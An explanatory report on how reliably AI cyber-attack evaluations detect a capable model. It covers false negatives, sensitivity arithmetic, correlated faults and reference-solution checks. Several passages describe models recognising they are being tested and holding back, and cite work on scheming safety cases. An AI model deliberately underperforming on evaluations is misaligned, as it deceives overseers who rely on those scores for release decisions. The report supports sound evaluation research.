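# Validity and Sensitivity of Cyber-Capability Evaluation Environments

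## What cyber evaluations test and what a failed run can mean

An offensive cyber evaluation tests whether an AI system can break into computers. The evaluator sets up a simulated target with a weakness, connects a language model to the target, tells the model what to attack and records whether the attack works. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

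A language model on its own only produces text. Software called the scaffold turns it into an agent by running the commands the model writes, returning the results and prompting it for the next one. The evaluation environment consists of the target systems, tools, network, instructions and scoring. The oracle determines whether an attempt succeeded, and may be a short program, a person or another model.

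A failed run is evidence of a weak model only if the environment would have recorded a success for a capable one. Many things can prevent a capable model from scoring, so a broken test can produce the same zero as a weak model.

### Four kinds of task

The most familiar format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which comes from public competitions where teams search for a "flag", a hidden piece of text that they submit for points (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, 2025). Suppose a web server hands out documents by file name, but its programmer forgot to restrict which files visitors can request, and the flag is in a file outside the public folder. An agent that notices the mistake requests that file, reads the flag and submits it. Cybench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method), consists of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag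 challenges. Government AI institutes used it in the joint testing exercise that *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) documents.

Another format starts from a published flaw. For example, an old release of a blogging program might have a known bug that lets visitors crash it, and the agent must use that bug to do so. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark, CVE-Bench, named after the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Its agents attack web applications with real flaws and must achieve one of several listed goals, such as knocking the service offline. The agent gets a description of the flaw in the "one-day" version but must find it unaided in the "zero-day" version.

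Exploit development tasks start after a flaw has been found. The agent receives an input that makes a program misbehave, such as an image file that crashes a viewer, and must use the flaw to control the program, for example by making the viewer run a command of the attacker's choosing when it opens the file. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), ExploitGym contains 898 such problems in ordinary programs, in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and in the core of the Linux operating system.

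A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The agent might start on a receptionist's computer in a mock company and have to reach the payroll database, stealing a password on one machine to get into the next. Evaluators often score the intermediate steps, or milestones, separately. CyScenarioBench, a private set of long challenges from the security-evaluation company Irregular, makes similar demands. Each challenge runs from reconnaissance through finding and exploiting a weakness to what the attacker does once inside, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Long tasks give the agent more chances to make mistakes and also have more parts that can break.

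### One run, from instruction to score

The file-server challenge could run in a set-up like the one Reflection AI describes for its own capture-the-flag runs. The evaluator's infrastructure starts two fresh machines on a network with no route to the internet: the target, which holds the flag file, and the agent's workstation, which has a command shell and standard security tools. The model then receives the target's address, the goal, the flag's format and, in some challenges, the target's source code.

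The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the workstation and returns the output, and the model writes another. This continues until the model submits the flag or reaches its limit, which was 1,000 commands in Reflection AI's tests. The oracle compares the submitted text with the planted flag and records a success or a failure. Evaluators who allow several attempts commonly count the task as solved if any one succeeds.

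*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that hosts the model, so an evaluator may have trouble reconstructing exactly what the agent saw.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use tests of AI agents, and organised it around two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that the evaluation gives a positive result if and only if the agent completed the task.

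Each "if and only if" contains two claims that fail in different ways. The examples below, all from Zhu and colleagues, concern benchmarks for web browsing (WebArena), graphics-processor code (KernelBench), desktop use (OSWorld) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified).

| Claim | What breaks it | Resulting error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task validity: a capable agent completes the task | An impossible task or an obstacle unrelated to the skill | False negative | Rate limits on WebArena's sites stopped agents from finishing tasks |
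| Task validity: an agent that completes the task is capable | A shortcut | False positive | KernelBench left correct answers in memory that agents' code could read |
| Outcome validity: a completed task gets a recorded success | An oracle that overlooks real successes | False negative | Websites changed after OSWorld's release and its scoring rules no longer matched them |
| Outcome validity: a recorded success means a completed task | An oracle that accepts too much | False positive | SWE-bench Verified passes faulty repairs when its tests miss unusual cases |

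Reading a failure uses only half of this table. Getting from "no recorded success" to "no capability" takes two steps. If every completed task gets a recorded success, then the missing record means that the agent did not complete the task. If every capable agent completes the task, then the incomplete task means that the agent was not capable. The two claims that guard against false positives play no part in this. A benchmark full of shortcuts can still give trustworthy failures, and a benchmark with flawless defences against cheating can give worthless ones. (Real agents vary from run to run, so in practice "every" becomes a probability, the sensitivity of the evaluation.)

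Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task-validity flaws in seven, outcome-validity flaws in seven and reporting shortcomings in all ten. The resulting relative errors in estimated performance were as high as 100%.

Cybench was the only cyber benchmark among the ten, so the 70% figure is not a defect rate for cyber evaluations. Cybench passed every check for task and outcome validity. People had verified the answers, each challenge had an automated solution, and the environment reset itself between runs. It lost marks only on reporting, for example because it gave no measures of statistical significance. For several of these checks, the assessment relies on Cybench's own paper. That is reasonable for judging a benchmark's design, but it can't establish whether another laboratory's installation of Cybench works.

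Most of the documented errors also inflated scores. Zhu and colleagues list six problems with measured effects among their main findings, and five of them raised scores. The sixth, in OSWorld, lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points after website changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the benchmark's browser section. Their corrections to CVE-Bench also removed an overestimate. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also looked for inflated scores, auditing 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks for scores that agents had obtained without the intended capability.

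This may mean that false negatives are rarer, or equally that they are harder to find. An agent that does nothing scored 38% on the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and anyone can run that test for false positives in an afternoon. A similar test for false negatives needs an attacker who is known to have the skill, because otherwise a false negative looks the same as a failure caused by lack of skill.

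### Five explanations of the same zero

Suppose that the run against the file server ends without a flag. At least five explanations fit.

1. The model lacks the capability. It never thinks of asking for a file outside the public folder.
2. The task has no solution as set up. The flag file is missing, or the web server died on starting.
3. Something blocks the agent before the skill comes into play. A tool doesn't work, the scaffold cuts off the output that contained the clue, or the model refuses to attack anything.
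4. The oracle misses the success. The model finds the flag and submits it inside quotation marks, and a strict comparison rejects it.
5. The agent had too few attempts, or too little time. A model that solves the challenge in three runs out of ten will fail a single run more often than not.

Readers of a score want to know only about the first, but the others are not unusual. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from published examinations of agent logs. In some benchmarks, tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of tasks from the research organisation METR, made one Claude model look 16% weaker than it was. Kirgis and colleagues' own study of τ-bench's airline tasks found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of the performance leading agents could achieve when required to succeed in all five attempts. People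 noticed and reported these cases, mostly outside cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are in cyber tests, but they show that the errors can be large.

Reflection AI found a minor case of the fourth explanation in its biology tests. The prompt asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS", and some models copied the dollar sign, so the scoring software treated their clear answers as missing. The company changed the scoring to ignore the sign. The joint government exercise's questions for analysing runs, listed in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, include whether the agent encountered missing or incorrect files on the virtual machine.

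A model may also fail because it recognises that it is in a test and holds back, which is more troubling than a refusal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The score is then a false negative even if the environment works correctly, because the model has the skill but did not show it.

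### Low scores as evidence of safety

A false negative in a safety evaluation can make a needed safeguard seem unnecessary, whereas in an ordinary benchmark it only lowers a model's place on a leaderboard. Gekker and colleagues write that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences, while one that is too strict can bring needless restrictions and a loss of trust. Two reports from 2026 show how developers draw reassurance from low scores.

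Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model with 32 billion parameters that anyone can download. Meta compared it with three other open models and, because its cyber results were comparable or lower, concluded that it fell within the "moderate" risk threshold of the company's safety framework. With ten 15-minute attempts at each task, the model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges and 1 of 12 private exploit-development tasks. Neither it nor the other three models took over any of ten practice machines from Hack The Box, an online platform for training security testers.

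Meta reports that it ran common capability benchmarks on the three comparison models, as regression tests, to check that its set-up had not silently reduced their capability. These tests can catch faults in how the models run, such as truncated answers, but not a dead service on a practice machine, because the benchmarks never use those machines. Meta also acknowledges that it may have underestimated the agents by giving them only two basic tools, a command shell and a Python interpreter. One comparison model sometimes offered general advice on how to solve a challenge without attempting it, which Meta describes as a possible "soft refusal".

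All four models scored zero for completing an attack on the Hack The Box machines, even though Meta told the agent what kinds of weakness each machine had and which steps to take. When the agent failed a step, the evaluators supplied the correct result and let it try the next one. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, so the machines were evidently running and the scaffold worked. But no model completed more than 83% of the steps on any machine, so the published results don't show that a whole attack can succeed in that environment. Difficulty may well be the entire reason for the zeros, since the same models also did badly at exploit development. Comparing the models can't establish this, however, because a fault near the end of the chain would have produced the same scores. A complete attack by a skilled person or a script could rule out such a fault.

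Reflection AI rated the cyber risk of Beam, its much larger open model, as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The main evidence was Beam's results on 50 private challenges from Irregular, ten of them from CyScenarioBench. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, and failed the single expert challenge. Irregular also ran a separate evaluation, in which Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the category, and completed no end-to-end scenario. Reflection AI also considered factors outside the tests, such as how little Beam adds to the tools attackers already have.

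Reflection AI states that the platform verifies the exact flag, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It concedes that a better scaffold could raise the scores materially, since it had not tuned its own for security work, but it considers the scaffold an unlikely explanation for the mostly unsolved long scenarios. In its account of the cyber tests, it does not mention reference solutions (known sequences of actions that should complete a task) or any check that each challenge was solvable as deployed. Irregular, which built the challenges, may well hold such evidence privately. Exact matching protects against accepting wrong answers, but not against a missing file or broken tool that makes a challenge unsolvable.

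Other models' results partly fill this gap. Most of the models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, and one solved the expert challenge. This is good evidence that these challenges could be solved and that the platform recorded the solutions. Beam's five failures on easy challenges therefore need an explanation specific to Beam. Weak skills are not an obvious explanation, because Beam solved the second-highest number of hard challenges. Refusals could produce this pattern, since Reflection AI trains Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests. So could a poor fit with the scaffold, or difficulty ratings that don't match what models find hard. The published breakdown by difficulty, challenge group and type cannot distinguish between these explanations. The long scenarios matter most to the claim that Beam cannot carry out an intrusion alone, but they have far fewer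 recorded successes.

### Recorded success and real attacks

Both companies add a separate caveat about whether success in the environment predicts success against a real, defended system. Meta notes that its tests leave out corporate network layouts, identity systems, monitoring software and defenders who respond. Reflection AI calls capture-the-flag challenges at best a proxy for real operations. Whether the environment registers a success when one occurs is a different question, and answering one does not answer the other.

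Kirgis and colleagues call the link between score and capability internal validity, and the link between capability and real-world performance external validity. Which of the two a problem affects depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure an agent's general ability to attack, a tight limit on how much text the model may generate makes the score misleading, which is a failure of internal validity. If it is meant to measure the agent only under that limit, the score is accurate, but it is uncertain how far it applies to other conditions, which is a question of external validity.

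The validity and sensitivity of an evaluation environment are matters of internal validity. Evaluators can check them within the environment by running an attack that should succeed and seeing whether the oracle records it. These checks cannot show how a model would fare against a security team that notices the intrusion and locks the stolen account, because the environment contains no such team. Evidence of how it would fare must come from other sources, such as exercises on monitored networks with live defenders, studies of whether people attack more effectively with the model's help, and records of real incidents.

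A model's failure to take over an undefended practice machine is decent evidence that it could not take over a defended company, provided the failure was genuine. If the practice machine was broken, the low score does not support that conclusion. Even a genuine failure is limited evidence, because a test can be harder than reality in some respects. As Gekker and colleagues point out, real attackers typically have full access to the internet, and nobody stops them after 15 minutes.

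## How likely a capable model is to be recorded as successful

A failure on a test that may be faulty is still some evidence that the model is weak. The strength of that evidence depends on the evaluation's sensitivity, the probability that it records a success for a model that has the capability. Elementary probability is enough to work out what raises sensitivity, what limits it and how much a failure should lower confidence in the model's capability. The numbers below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source, and none measures a real environment.

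### Sensitivity and specificity

The two terms come from medicine. In *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity is the proportion of people with a condition who correctly get a positive result, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who correctly get a negative one. In a cyber evaluation the condition is the capability, and a positive result is a recorded success. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models that have some capability and 100 that lack it:

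| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded success | 82 true positives | 0 false positives |
| Recorded failure | 18 false negatives | 100 true negatives |

*From blue November to broader diagnosis* uses the same grid for medical tests and calculates both measures down the columns. Here sensitivity is 82/100, or 0.82, and specificity is 100/100, or 1.

The column headings depend on an unstated threshold for capability. One model might break into the file server in nine attempts out of ten and another in one attempt out of twenty. Both can do it, but the test will miss the weaker model far more often. A sensitivity figure therefore needs a stated level of capability, such as "breaks into this server in three attempts out of ten".

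Diagnostic tests in medicine also tend to miss mild cases. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of biopsies for a stomach bacterium, notes that sensitivity depends on the severity of the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, add that a test developed in a high-risk population will typically be less sensitive in a low-risk one. An evaluator who checks an environment only with the strongest available attacker is likely to overestimate its sensitivity to models just above the danger threshold, which matter most for release decisions.

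*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this dependence mathematically. It places danger on a single scale, assigns the tests a detection rate at each level, and takes the highest level detected as its estimate of the AI system's danger. If the detection rate is a constant c, the probability that the estimate falls more than d below the true level is e^(−cd). The chance of falling more than one unit short is therefore 37% at a rate of 1 and 5% at a rate of 3. Bova et al. concede that evaluators will usually find such rates hard to quantify.

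### One task and several attempts

A capable model can lose its recorded success at four points. Let

- v be the probability that the task is solvable as deployed,
- r the probability that the agent exercises the skill in a given attempt, rather than refusing or getting stuck on a broken tool,
- p the probability that it then succeeds, and
- g the probability that the oracle accepts the success.

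On a solvable task, one attempt produces a recorded success with probability r·p·g and no recorded success with probability 1 − r·p·g. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − r·p·g)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r·p·g)^k. An unsolvable task produces no successes however many attempts the agent gets. Multiplying by v gives

sensitivity = v × [1 − (1 − r·p·g)^k]

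*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the bracketed expression, with a single success probability in place of r·p·g, for independent attempts that are equally likely to succeed. A given task either works or doesn't, so v describes the evaluator's knowledge of whether it works. It might be the share of similar tasks found to work when checked.

Take v = 0.9, r = 0.8, p = 0.3 and g = 0.9. Then r·p·g is 0.216, and one attempt has a sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.216, or about 0.19. An evaluator who runs this test once will miss a capable model four times out of five, although three of the four probabilities look respectable. Ten attempts raise the sensitivity to about 0.82. Changing only p shows how much the answer depends on the level of capability:

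| Skill on a working task (p) | Sensitivity, one attempt | Sensitivity, ten attempts | Limit for unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Benchmark reports often give the probability of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits the usual estimator to Chen and colleagues. The evaluator makes n runs, counts the successes, and computes the chance that k of those runs, drawn at random, would include at least one success. With three successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer than k runs, so ten runs can't give an unbiased estimate of an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

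Averaging success rates over a suite before accounting for repeated attempts can also overstate the chance of success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of tasks and 0.8 on the rest, which averages 0.35. Putting 0.35 into the formula for ten attempts gives a 99% chance of at least one success. Applying the formula to each kind of task and then averaging the results gives 92%, because extra attempts add little on the easy tasks.

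### What repetition cannot repair

The formula assumes that attempts on a working task are independent. This assumption fails if one attempt changes the target for the next, or if the same cause makes the agent fail every time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. By the same reasoning, an agent's run of 1,000 commands is one attempt.

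The factor v in the formula does not depend on k, so more attempts cannot raise sensitivity above v. With the example's values, twenty attempts give a sensitivity of 0.89 and fifty give 0.90, which is the limit. Failed attempts also become less informative as they accumulate. If a capable model has failed ten times, the chance that the task is broken has risen from 10% to 56%, and the chance of a recorded success has fallen from 19% on the first attempt to 10% on the eleventh. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect for medical tests that tend to agree. Among patients who test negative on one, the other is less sensitive than usual.

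The oracle can also limit how often a capable model is recorded as successful. Suppose the oracle checks for a new administrator account to determine whether a web server was taken over, but a model takes over the server by planting a program that accepts remote commands. The takeover is real, but the oracle records a failure because there is no new account. If the model always attacks this way, g is zero for that model and repeated attempts won't help. If it varies its method, some attempts will satisfy the oracle, so repetition helps.

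So a g of 0.9 could mean that the oracle randomly loses one success in ten, or that there is a 10% chance that it rejects every success this model will ever produce. Likewise, an r of 0.8 could mean that the model refuses in a fifth of attempts, or that it refuses every attempt on a fifth of tasks. An obstacle that persists belongs outside the square brackets, next to v:

| Obstacles that persist across attempts | One attempt | Ten attempts | Limit |
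|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Unsolvable task, rejected method | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Unsolvable task, rejected method, refusal | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Every row has the same value in the one-attempt column, so an evaluator who knows only the average single-attempt success rate cannot tell which row applies.

Ecologists who survey ponds for toads use a statistical model with the same structure. In *Unraveling fine-scale habitat use for secretive species*, a site either has the species or doesn't, and each visit to an occupied site detects it with some probability. Repeat visits make it possible to estimate occupancy and detection separately. Evaluators with many tasks and several runs of each could use the same method to estimate how many tasks a model will never score on. Determining whether those tasks are broken or merely too hard for the model would require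 a check that doesn't use the model's own results.

### How far a failure should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. In the table of 200 models, 118 have a recorded failure and 18 of those are capable, so a failure leaves an 18/118 chance, about 15%, that the model is capable. The prior probability was 50%, because half of the models had the capability. In general, with prior probability π, sensitivity s and no false positives,

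P(capable | failure) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

With a sensitivity of 0.5 and the same prior, the probability falls only to 33%. After a single attempt in the example, which has a sensitivity of 0.19, it falls only to 45%, so the attempt provides very little evidence.

How likely a model is to have a skill after failing a test depends on the prior probability as well as the test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that the proportion of negative results that are correct changes with how common the condition is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Two evaluators with different priors can therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. If related tests had already made an evaluator 90% confident that a model had the skill, a failure at a sensitivity of 0.82 would lower that confidence to 62%, while an evaluator who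 started at 10% would end at 2%.

Unless sensitivity is perfect, false positives also make a failure weaker evidence that a model is incapable. Suppose half of the incapable models pass by finding a shortcut. Failures then come from 18 capable models and 50 incapable ones, and the chance that a failed model is capable rises from 15% to 26%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often incapable models fail than capable ones. Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research lab, gives an example from red-teaming, where testers try to draw harmful output from a model. One procedure succeeds with probability 0.90 against a dangerous model and 0.10 against an acceptable one. For a second procedure, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85. Five failures of the second procedure are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the first.

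The acceptable probability of danger depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The evidence must then cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100. With no false positives, a failure multiplies the odds by 1 − s, where s is the sensitivity, so this regulator needs a sensitivity of at least 0.99. The example task has a sensitivity of at most 0.9 because it may be broken, so a failure on it can cut the odds by a factor of ten at most.

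Ecologists have a formula for the number of visits they need before declaring a species absent, and *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability* applies it to amphibians in French ponds. With a prior of 0.5 and a detection probability of 0.216 per visit, 13 fruitless visits bring the chance that the species is present below 5%. With the same numbers, 13 failed attempts at a task would bring the chance that a model is capable below 5% if the task were certain to work. If the task has only a 0.9 probability of working (v = 0.9), that chance never falls below 9%, however many attempts fail, and the evaluator would do better to use some of that effort to check the task.

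All of this requires an estimate of sensitivity. Kaur's method is to put a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, through the same procedure. She writes that laboratories routinely construct such models but almost never report how often the procedure detects the capability in them. She also warns that the estimate will be too high if the model under test holds back when it detects an evaluation and the reference model does not.

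### What a row of zeros bounds

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict on capability, an evaluator may want to know how high the success rate could be after seeing no successes. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, answer this for small clinical trials in which no patient suffered a given side effect. If the true rate is q, then n independent trials all come out at zero with probability (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is down to 5%:

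upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten attempts at a task fail, the upper limit on the recorded success rate is about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 attempts, all of them failures. The common shortcut of 3/n would give 30% for ten attempts, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. Meta's coding model failed all ten attempts at 11 of 12 exploit-development tasks, so the results for any one of those 11 tasks, taken alone, are compatible with a recorded success rate of up to 26%.

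By the same arithmetic, an attacker with a 26% success rate who tries ten more times has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. This is why Carter and Woolson caution against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial showed no side effects.

For attacks with several steps, the bound also depends on how much progress an attacker loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones. The task tested whether an AI system could spread itself rather than break into a computer, but the same statistics apply. With 97.5% confidence, these forty failures bound an agent's chance of completing the task at 1%, provided the agent makes no more than a certain number of attempts,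 counting each try at a milestone as one. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, that limit is 169 attempts by a formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit is 10. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the lower limit is probably the better guide to an undetected cyber attack.

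These limits apply to the recorded success rate, and they can be used to infer the model's skill only if the environment works. On a solvable task the recorded rate is r·p·g. If r is 0.8 and g is 0.9, a recorded rate of at most 0.26 means that p is at most 0.26/0.72, or about 0.36. If the model refuses four times out of five, r is 0.2, and the same division gives a number above 1, so ten zeros put no limit on p. If the task is broken, the recorded rate is exactly zero however skilled the attacker is. The formula still returns 26%, which is correct for the recorded rate but has no bearing on skill. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the similar question of how thorough the detection methods were in drug trials that report no harm.

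### Defects that many tasks share

A large suite can reduce the chance of missing a capability, because a model that fails one faulty task may still succeed on others. Suppose several tasks test the same capability, each with a sensitivity of 0.82. If the results are independent, a capable model fails both of two tasks with probability 0.03 and all of three with probability 0.006, which would satisfy Kaur's regulator.

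Tasks in one suite are seldom that independent. They often share a scaffold, a scoring program and a workstation image, and a bad update to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, can disable the tools for all of them. The table compares two suites in which each task has a 10% chance of being unsolvable. Faults occur independently in each task of one suite, while in the other a single shared fault makes every task unsolvable. Each entry is the probability that a model is capable given that it failed every task, if that probability was 50% before testing.

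| Tasks, all failed | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| 40 | practically 0% | 9.1% |

When the tasks share a fault, the first two provide nearly all the information. Running the other 38 uses money and computing time without changing the conclusion.

Faults that affect only part of a suite have a milder effect, and survey statisticians have a standard correction for it called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 40 tasks in four groups of ten, each group with its own machine image, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 and about 21 effective tasks. A correlation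 of 0.5 leaves about 7. A correlation of 1 leaves four, one for each group, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise describes a perfectly correlated cluster as acting like a single observation. Kaur notes that the correction is an approximation for variances, so the effective sample size shouldn't be used directly in the formula for the upper limit.

ρ can be hard to estimate from the scores. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual adjustment to standard errors, and a cyber suite may have fewer than 50 tasks in total. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating error bars on simulated clustered questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size tested. Even that method can't estimate ρ from the scores if a fault has broken every task, because the scores are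 then all zero and don't vary.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the variance of a suite's average score into a part due to chance in individual runs, which shrinks with more runs per task, and a part due to differences between tasks, which doesn't. For 40 tasks drawn from the mixture in their example, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points with one run per task, 4.6 with ten, and 4.1 with unlimited runs. Their calculation treats the tasks as independent, so it doesn't include the additional error from a defect that several tasks share.

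The shared cause may also lie in the model. If it recognises that it is being tested and holds back, it will do so on many tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't expose it. Kaur argues that when one such decision governs all the results, their combined information cannot exceed what passes through that decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises both problems about the evaluations Google DeepMind used to argue that a model could not scheme against its developers. Because the model may have underperformed, the results are lower bounds on its capability, and together they provide even less evidence if the evaluations are not independent.

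## Whether a task can be solved as deployed

A model's failures alone don't show whether a task is broken or just hard. The additional evidence usually comes from running a reference solution in the model's place. How strongly a successful run shows that the task can be solved depends on what the author wrote into the solution and which parts of the environment it used.

### What solvability requires

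A task is solvable as deployed if a sufficiently skilled attacker could complete it with only the agent's information, tools, permissions, network access and budget, choosing each step based on the instructions and what earlier steps revealed. Guessing the flag by luck should not count, because that would make every capture-the-flag challenge solvable.

Suppose that in the file-server challenge a public page names a backup file, which is stored outside the public folder and contains the flag. A skilled attacker reads the page, requests the file and submits the flag. This becomes impossible if the page doesn't load, if the workstation has no program for sending web requests and the agent may not install one, or if a firewall blocks the workstation from reaching the server. It is also impossible if the file needs a password that takes three hours to guess and the run stops after two.

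Whether a task can be solved therefore depends on how it is installed and what limits apply. Meta gave its coding model 15 minutes per attempt. A task whose fastest solution takes 20 minutes is unsolvable under that limit, even if a person with several hours would find it easy.

### Who has solved it, and from where

Evaluators may mean different things when they call a task solvable. At a minimum, they mean that it is solvable in principle, meaning that the target contains a weakness of a kind that attackers have exploited before, even if nobody has tried to exploit it in this target.

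A task's author has often solved it. That rules out some basic mistakes, but the author knows the weakness and the flag's location, and may have tested the task on their own laptop before anyone built the final environment. An attempt by an independent person who receives only the agent's instructions is better evidence about those instructions, because a missing hint will stop that person too. If a team solved a challenge in a public competition, that provides the same kind of evidence, but only for the version used there.

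Someone may also have solved the task through the agent's interface, using the agent's workstation, account, tools and network and submitting the result to the real oracle. This catches installation faults that nobody working elsewhere would notice. It doesn't replace a solution by an independent person, because a script that never reads the instructions can complete a task even if they name the wrong server. But an independent person may rely on a graphical web browser that the agent doesn't have, so an evaluator who wants to trust a failure should have both kinds of solution.

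### Running a reference solution

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, distributes a free software package for building cyber evaluations. AISI's announcement, *Inspect Cyber*, lists verifying solvability among the practices the package promotes. The package's documentation, *Configuration Validation*, ranks it as the most important check before running an evaluation. The procedure for the file server is as follows.

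1. Write the solution as a script. It fetches the public page, picks out the name of the backup file, requests the file and prints the flag.
2. Create a solution variant of the task. Inspect Cyber lets developers define several versions of a task, with different prompts or files, on the same target. The solution variant adds the script to the files that the agent receives.
3. Start the environment as for a real run and call the function `verify_solutions()`, which executes the script instead of calling a model.
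4. Pass the result through the scoring pipeline. In AISI's example, the scorer checks whether the output includes the planted flag.
5. Investigate any score below the maximum, which AISI treats as a sign of a possible misconfiguration. The script may also be out of date, so a failed check does not prove that the task is impossible.
6. Repeat the check whenever the target, the workstation, the network rules or the scorer changes.

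The check runs without a model, so it takes few resources and its result does not depend on which model the evaluator plans to test. Without a model, it also cannot test the scaffold or the prompt. AISI mentions that an agent can also run the script through its usual scaffold, if the prompt tells it to execute the file and get the flag. If a cooperative model fails even at this, the fault is probably somewhere between the commands it issues and the recorded score.

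The solution variant also differs from the variant the model will get. If the model's variant lacks a required data file that the solution variant includes, the check will pass even though the task is impossible.

Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made AI tests, includes 39 of Cybench's 40 challenges, having dropped one over its licence. Its documentation page, *Cybench*, gives a single command that runs the reference solution for each challenge that has one. A perfect result covers only those challenges, so an evaluator should compare the number verified with the number in the suite. Users can also choose between a sandbox with unrestricted network access and one that filters which internet domains the agent can reach. A solution that downloads a tool may work in the first and fail in the second, so running the reference solutions shows only whether they work in the sandbox and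 settings the evaluator used.

### The Kali Linux failure

AISI supports repeating the check with an example involving Kali Linux, which many evaluations install on the agent's workstation. A change in Kali made many of these evaluations impossible to solve, so a suite can stop working even if no one edits its tasks. AISI does not describe the change or say how many evaluations it affected, so the example can't establish how common such breaks are. AISI points out that developers might discover such a break only when they run the whole suite, with little time left to fix it.

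AISI recommends verifying solutions as part of continuous integration, in which software automatically repeats a set of tests as a project develops. The Kali fault came from outside the developers' own code, so a check that runs only after they edit that code could miss it for months. A scheduled check on freshly built machines would find it sooner. Alternatively, developers can save a working copy of the workstation and start every run from it, which keeps later changes out.

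Reference solutions are well suited to finding faults that a whole suite shares. If 40 scripts that worked last week all fail today, the cause is probably a shared fault rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

### What a working solution leaves open

AISI advises developers to keep solution scripts realistic by avoiding privileged knowledge of the evaluation. In the extreme case, a script prints the flag from the author's notes. It will earn a perfect score even if the target is switched off, because it tests only the oracle. More often a script skips a step or two, and each kind of resource offers a way to do so:

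| What the agent may lack | How a script can succeed anyway |
|---|---|
| Information | It contains the backup file's name, although the page that mentions the file is missing |
| Tools | It brings its own copy of a program that the workstation lacks |
| Permissions | It runs as administrator, while the agent has an ordinary account |
| Network access | It runs from a machine on the far side of the firewall |
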